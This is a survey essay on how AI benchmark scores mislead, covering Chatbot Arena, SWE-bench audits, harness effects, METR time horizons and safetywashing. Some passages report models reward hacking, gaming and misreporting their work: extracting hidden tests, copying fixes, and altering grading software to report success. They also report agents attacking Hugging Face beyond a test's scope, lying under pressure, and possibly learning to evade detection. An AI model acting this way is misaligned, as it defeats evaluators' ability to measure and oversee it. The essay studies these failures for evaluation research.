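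"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. Arena conversations may instead be good material for teaching a model to chat, which a multiple-choice test would not detect. A third test, using open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Arena prompts do repeat enough to make recent data valuable, though, as 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

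### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues mainly asked the Arena to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw one, and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena denied having a secret policy, pointing out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests the rules had not been clear about this.

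Arena's current policy, last updated in April 2026, does state this, subject to the site's capacity. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. If Arena lists a model before general release, its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires the company to promise publicly that everyone will have access within two weeks of the score.

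The preliminary label deals with luck, which was the smaller part of the gain in the example above. The promise of access makes it harder for a company to list a score for a model that the public never gets. But Arena still sends the results of private tests only to the company, which may withdraw a variant at any time. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a published score is the best of two attempts or of thirty.

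### Researchers who distrust the rankings

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed six students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science for *The Trust Paradox*. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems or privacy, and one in another field. The main finding was that they distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to narrow the choice of models. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

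The study describes this attitude as common to all eight interviewees, but its tally of interview themes records it for six. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them as a filter. The paradox therefore seems to apply mostly to the minority who consult rankings at all. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven brought up benchmark manipulation.

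All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed tests, even though five mentioned that people could manipulate the votes. One reason was that they could understand a vote, whereas a researcher outside language processing could not tell what the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU meant. Seven of the eight asked for leaderboards to show what each model costs to use, which was the most common request.

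These proportions cannot be generalized to computer science as a whole, because the study interviewed only eight people, recruited largely through one Canadian university, and a single researcher coded the interviews. The differences between fields in what reviewers ask for are more interesting. All three language-processing researchers reported that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems or privacy reported no such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper did not use a larger model, which the university's computing budget could not have paid for.

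## SWE-bench and the scores quoted at model launches, 2023 to 2026

A program can check whether computer code is correct, whereas nobody checks the answers that Arena visitors prefer. This helps to explain why companies routinely quote coding benchmarks when they launch a model. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best known of these in *SWE-bench*.

### A bug report and hidden tests

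Programmers keep much of the world's open software on GitHub, a website where users can report bugs. A developer who fixes a bug often adds tests, short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that included tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

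One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics program with a function that solves equations such as $x^5 \equiv 289 \pmod{17}$, where $x^5$ must leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, one solution is 0, but a user reported that the function left it out. The model gets this report and the whole program as it stood before the repair, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests used to grade the patch, and it gets credit only if they all pass. These are the tests that failed before the repair, along with others (typically about 50) that check that nothing else has broken.

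In October 2023 the best score on SWE-bench was 1.96%, by Anthropic's Claude 2. A search program chose which files the model read. When the researchers instead gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had changed, it scored 4.8%, so from the beginning the score depended on more than the model. OpenAI later noted that GPT-4 had scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller selection of the tasks, depending on the software around it. Researchers call this software, which includes the prompts, tools and memory a model has during a test, the harness or scaffold.

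Jimenez and colleagues also looked for contamination, which should affect older problems more, by comparing scores on problems from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both, which they found promising. But Claude 2's scores were only 4.9% and 4.2%, and with so few successes the comparison could have missed a large effect. They also pointed out that anyone could keep adding newer problems, but the version that companies came to quote was a fixed set.

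### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI and the original SWE-bench researchers made SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI admitted that it was probably overzealous. The developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI then chose 500 tasks from those that remained.

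GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were somewhat easier, and fewer than 10% of them would take a developer over an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing unfair tasks accounted for part of the increase.

OpenAI had a safety reason for doing this. It used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, as one sign of how well a model could work without supervision. Tests that reject correct solutions would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since fairer tests meant higher scores.

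Tests that accept wrong solutions got less attention in this exercise. The developers had to rate whether the tests rejected valid answers, but could report easily fooled tests only in a box for other comments. Outside researchers studied this problem. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed the original benchmark and found that some of the bug reports already contained the solution, and that some of the patches were wrong or changed different files from the real fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) pointed out that the grading software for Verified ran only the test files that the project's developers had changed, which may not cover everything a patch can break. *SWE-ABS* (2026) proposed writing deliberately wrong but plausible patches and adding tests until those patches fail.

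### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, each of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

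- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details the description never mentioned. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- 18.8% had tests that checked for extra behaviour. The SymPy task is an example, because the real developer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the model saw only the report about the missing 0.
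- 5.1% had other problems.

These are shares of the hard problems, and they amount to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record, which explains much of the slowdown. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could not have found many whose tests were too easy, and the true share of faulty tasks is probably higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

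OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one problem required an option named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that the model had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced that option. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, about as much as the field had gained in six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing.

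To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. A second model judged how much each one disclosed, and a third checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

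This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, because OpenAI published examples without a count. OpenAI also wrote that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gave no figures. Its conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly" reflected exposure is therefore plausible but unquantified. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

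### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, longer code changes, and written requirements for each task. Safety organisations also used it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it would track the benchmark partly to "ground AI safety discussions" and would run every model in the same harness.

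The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps by themselves) then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro, less than five months after making it.

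If 30% of the tasks were broken, a score of 80.3% means the best model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had weak tests that an incomplete solution could pass. To pass the others, the model must have guessed an unstated detail, remembered the answer, or looked it up. At least some models did look up answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro after seeing models copy fixes from the projects' histories.

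Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), of Scale AI and Reflection AI, measured how much this mattered while preparing *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark released in October 2026. One leading model copied the real solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of those tasks. The model could therefore often do the work itself and copied anyway, but the other 114 successes, about 16 percentage points on the original 731 tasks, depended on access to GitHub.

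For the repair, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every fault that an automated audit had flagged. Whenever someone rewrote a task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This does not contradict OpenAI's 30%, because in 223 of the 480 they changed only the files that control the grading.

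With the network closed and the tasks repaired, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. The best models had almost no room to improve on the repaired benchmark from the day it was released. Dan and colleagues therefore also published a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Each of these tasks is worth about two percentage points, so Opus 5's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 98.0% to 90.2%, is a difference of four tasks. The results also show that the best models are very good at this kind of work, although the two audits might leave the impression that the high scores were mostly an illusion. The faults had helped models on some tasks and held them back on others.

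### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, scores models by how few moves they need compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
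|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The difference lies in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. With these features and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points, and the better runs were also cheaper.

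OpenAI had worked this out in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. When Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same comparison, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

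I don't think either figure is the true one. The comparative claim on Qiu's ladder needs matched conditions, which the standard harness supplies. For a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with the tools that come with it, 99.9% is closer. The higher figure also matters for judging misuse, since a person with bad intentions would use the better harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and says that even 99.9% does not show that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

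Other test conditions can change scores slightly or substantially. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks and Anthropic tested one of its models on 489, because some tasks would not run on their machines. Leaving them out changed one model's score by about 0.1 points. But when Epoch AI upgraded its own harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports a Northwestern University experiment on 112 real security bugs, in which telling a model how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. The choice of test made an even larger difference, as the newest model's patches stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time but passed the developers' own tests only about 61% of the time.

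### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring decisions made after the model has finished can also matter. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol extracted information about the hidden tests.

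| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

The figures differ so much partly because of how a time horizon works. METR fits a curve of roughly the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

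where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the model succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks. Then $h$ is about 12 hours. If relabelling the cheating attempts raises the success rate to 85%, $h$ becomes about 177 hours, far longer than any task in the example. A fairly small number of long tasks can therefore decide the result.

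Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. There is a case for each rule, because a solution obtained by cheating doesn't show that the model could do the job, but marking it as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but still concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

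### When the model pursues the score

Baidu's team sent in too many entries and Meta tuned a model to voters' taste, both to get higher scores. A model can now pursue a score too, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever their code passes the tests. The training program can't distinguish a real repair from another way of making the tests pass, so it reinforces both.

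Faulty training tasks may make this worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection that developers use to train coding agents. Two families of models wrote alternative fixes that followed each task's description but differed in some detail from the real fix, then ran the tests on them. By this method, 1,091 of the tasks reject valid fixes, though the two families disagreed about 128 of these. A model that trains on such tasks gets no reward for some correct answers and is rewarded for guessing what the tests require. Whether this teaches models to cheat is a further question.

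It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In the Northwestern experiment, one agent searched the project's history and reproduced an earlier related fix almost line for line. The researchers called this reasonable, since a human developer would do the same, and blamed the benchmark for leaving the answer accessible. Dan and colleagues describe agents that altered the surrounding software to make the grading program report success, which few people would defend.

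This kind of behaviour affected an outside company in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol attacked targets outside its scope 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

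METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they may only have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to a score of 0%, particularly if a model can tell that it is in a test.

### Who finds the faults, and when

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified when the best score was 80.9%, and for SWE-bench Pro when it was 80.3%. OpenAI says it examined Verified because progress on it had slowed. That fits the suspicion that companies examine a benchmark only once it no longer sets them apart from their competitors.

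The suspicion is only partly right. OpenAI examined the original SWE-bench in 2024, when the best score was 20%, and said that contamination was likely. Outside researchers reported leaked answers and weak tests in 2024 and 2025. So at least the general kinds of fault were known well before anyone stopped quoting the scores. Some faults also come to light late for an innocent reason. When models solve only 2% of tasks, it is hard to tell impossible tasks from difficult ones. When a strong model fails a task, it is easier to see whether the task itself is at fault. Strong models also make checking less work, as OpenAI found with Pro.

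Which scores get checked is more worrying than when they are checked. OpenAI looked for unfair tests in 2024, and its own model's score doubled. It looked into the ARC-AGI-3 harness because its score seemed too low. Nobody has the same incentive to investigate a score that seems too high, just as authors rarely retune a baseline they have already beaten. OpenAI's contamination study is an exception, because OpenAI published evidence against its own model, though also against two competitors' models.

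Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that companies still quote scores they doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should include an "audit trail" listing what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how the benchmark's makers limited leaks. Under this proposal, leaderboards would also show the score on any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI's audits would not fully meet this standard, because it did not release its verdicts on individual Pro tasks.

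OpenAI would rather have experts write new tests in private, since models can't train on problems that nobody has published. But people found the faults in SWE-bench because anyone could download the tasks and run them, and outsiders can't do that with a private test. The GPT-5.5 announcement reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal coding test, against 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra notes that it disclosed nothing about the test's contents or who had checked it. A company could still publish the results of an independent audit without publishing the questions, and this would matter most for tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

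## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

SWE-bench's faults made it hard to tell how well a model writes code. A safety benchmark can be free of such faults and still mislead people, because models may score higher on it simply by becoming more capable. A developer can then train a bigger model and report its higher score as progress in safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone means to deceive. The paper compares AI with ordinary computing, where people can usually tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, companies could pass off work on faster machines as security research. A safety benchmark that rewards capability also gives developers another reason to pursue capability.

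### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered school arithmetic, medical exam questions, common sense and similar skills. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were spread out. Then they looked for the weighted sum of the 12 columns on which the models differed most. Statisticians call the weights the first principal component. A model's capability score is

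$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, w_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from the French company Mistral, came out at 4.85, and a very small Qwen model at −7.56.

A single number is a fair summary only if the benchmarks mostly agree. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models, and for 78.3% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The chat figure follows almost directly from how alike the tests are. If every pair of $b$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first principal component captures a share of

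$$\frac{1 + (b-1)\,r}{b}$$

of the variance. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5%, which with 12 benchmarks gives 70.2%. So "general capability" here means whatever 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning have in common, and the score leaves out nearly a third of the variation even on those tests.

Next the researchers scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two sets of scores by Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' places in each ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two places and there are $n$ models with no ties, the correlation is

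$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues calculated a similar correlation with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train each model. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. They call a correlation below 40% low.

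### The correlations by area

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (harmful choices in text games) | −49.9 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 |
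| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| Supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8 |
| | GPQA | 77.7 |
| Resisting manipulation | ANLI (trick questions about text) | 81.5 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| | GCG (jailbreaks found by a search program) | −28.4 |
| Ignorance of weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers had used to measure alignment, correlated with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks did with one another. This is unsurprising, since people prefer competent answers. GPQA, in the supervision row, is a less fair example. Its makers hoped this set of graduate-level science questions would be used in experiments on how people can supervise systems that know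 more than they do, so a high score on it was never much of a claim about safety.

The large negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, and its safety score falls as accuracy rises, so models that know more in general look more dangerous. Sycophancy also got worse as models grew.

Ren and colleagues think arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure are a poor substitute for checking. ANLI and jailbreaks both test whether someone can trick a model, yet ANLI rises with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) falls slightly. The same can happen with two metrics for one property. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which one can split into two parts:

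$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c) - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1 - a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $a(c)$ is the share of answers with that confidence that are right. Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their refinement terms are 0.09 and 0.24. Since a lower Brier score is better, the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric that uses only the calibration error.

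The clearest case of a company misusing such a score involves BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. Others contain the answer and are included for comparison. Scores on the questions that contain the answer had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers still presented them as safety results. Ren and colleagues also blame grant applications and the habit of counting anything by a safety team as safety work, though they do not measure how common either problem is.

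The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 62.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same families. Some benchmarks that Ren and colleagues classify as having a low or high correlation could easily belong on the other side of their 40% cutoff.

### What later studies found

The 2024 figures are out of date. The leading models in that study, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind current ones, and correlations can change as models improve. For example, TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Its makers found that larger models did worse, because they had learned the misconceptions better, but by 2024 the trend had reversed with still larger models.

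Several of the same researchers then tried to build a test of honesty that would not just measure knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 items, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They asked a model about the fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it consistently believed. A separate prompt gave it a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. By their definition, a model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the truth. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Ten well-known models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the items.

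Bigger models therefore knew more but were no more honest, a difference that a test separating knowledge from honesty should reveal. However, the benchmark does not count a model without a consistent belief as lying, and small models probably have fewer consistent beliefs, so part of the −59.9% may reflect their lack of knowledge rather than greater honesty.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models take up dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and spreading copies of themselves. Its safety score had a correlation of only about 0.10 with Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of the Arena and among the most vulnerable models, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much safer. The study used the Arena rating to measure general capability, although a year earlier Ren and colleagues had tested whether the same rating measured alignment.

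*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked whether general ability explains why models are easier to attack in some languages than others. Across ten models and ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks ($r$ = −0.47). The correlation almost disappeared ($r$ = −0.03) after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. So a model that did better in Spanish than those averages would predict was not unusually safe in Spanish. The raw averages also suggest that ability doesn't explain the differences between languages. Models were only 1.5 points less accurate in Spanish than in English, but attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time in Spanish and 34.5% in English. The tests differed by country as well as language, so language may not be the cause of that gap.

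### Pass rates and risk

A safety benchmark that measures something separate from capability must also be informative about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of known risks, five bring in problems that researchers already understand from other parts of machine learning, and only two could reveal a risk that nobody had anticipated. Across all 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) score models mainly or only by the share of items they pass or fail.

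The 81% figure arises partly because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and people can't easily write questions about dangers they haven't thought of. This becomes a problem when somebody concludes from a good score that a model is safe in general. The authors coded the benchmarks themselves, with a second author checking each one, and describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

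A review of 210 benchmarks contrasts pass rates with probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Engineers list the ways something could go wrong and estimate how likely and how bad each would be. A pass rate leaves out most of this. A model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests scores 99% whether the one it answers asks for an insulting joke or for help with a weapon, and whether people make such a request every minute or once a decade. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

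To bring in likelihood, Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category, which they take from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, but two of their four printed results do not follow from it:

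| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed figure for violence can't be right because it exceeds the prevalence, which would mean that the model gave harmful answers about violence more often than people raised the subject. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which give results of 0.0115 and 0.0012 respectively. The main table swaps the two rows' refusal rates and results but leaves their prevalences in place.

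With the correct figures, the model would answer about ten times as many harmful requests for sexual content as for violence, and about a thousand times as many as for self-harm, although it refuses at least 80% of the requests in every category. The error reverses one comparison without weakening the general argument. The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, and that WildChat's users resemble those of other services, which Yu and colleagues do not claim. It also ignores severity, since fewer people ask about self-harm but one bad answer could do much more damage.

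Their other worked example puts severity in by estimating the yearly copyright liability of a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five rough figures:

- a 0.6% chance that GPT-4 Turbo complies with a jailbreak asking for copyrighted text
- a 1% share of requests that are jailbreaks
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement ends in a lawsuit
- 3.65 million requests a year
- a typical award of $31,591

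The product is about $14,000, rounded to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. This is only an illustration, but the formula calls for the average loss, and the typical award used here, $31,591, is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale. The awards vary so much that, if they follow a bell curve on that scale, their average is about 13 times higher and the yearly liability is nearer $180,000. A few very large losses make up most of the total, and a pass rate is least informative about those.

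Models can also rank differently on risk than on safety. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the researchers assigned 59% of teenage use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. A health agency deciding where to act first would want the usage-weighted figure, while a parent choosing between the two models would want the unweighted one.

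Some researchers doubt that this kind of assessment suits AI. Roel Dobbe, whom Yu and colleagues cite, argues that AI failures come from complex interactions between people and systems, whereas probabilistic methods suit components that break at random. Yu and colleagues answer that nuclear power stations are complex too, and that engineers there use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins, without treating them as the whole truth. This defence seems fair for harms that happen often enough to be counted, but it is harder to apply to a harm that has never happened, because there is no frequency to start from.

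### Answering "unsafe" every time

Many newer safety benchmarks test agents, which can do harm by acting as well as by answering. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was safe. Its headline metric is $F_1$, which combines precision $P$, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

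$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so $R = 1$. Its precision is simply the share $p$ of records that are unsafe, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In R-Judge, $p$ is 0.527, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an $F_1$ of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, from 0.30 to 0.57, even though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, but its $F_1$ of 0.702 was only 0.012 higher than the program's. This weakness of $F_1$ was already well known. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would avoid it, because the program would then get 0.5.

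Whether R-Judge looks like safetywashing also depends on the metric. $F_1$ correlated at +0.76 with MMLU scores, but the share of harmless records that a model labels safe, computed from the same answers, correlated at only +0.16.

Two of the other benchmarks put the model in charge of an agent. InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task it completes. Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models on both of these and on R-Judge. Here are the places of five of them, with R-Judge scored by the share of harmless records cleared:

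| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| o3-mini | 1st | 6th (tied) | 4th |
| Mistral-Nemo | 5th | 16th | 15th |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4th | 12th | 8th |

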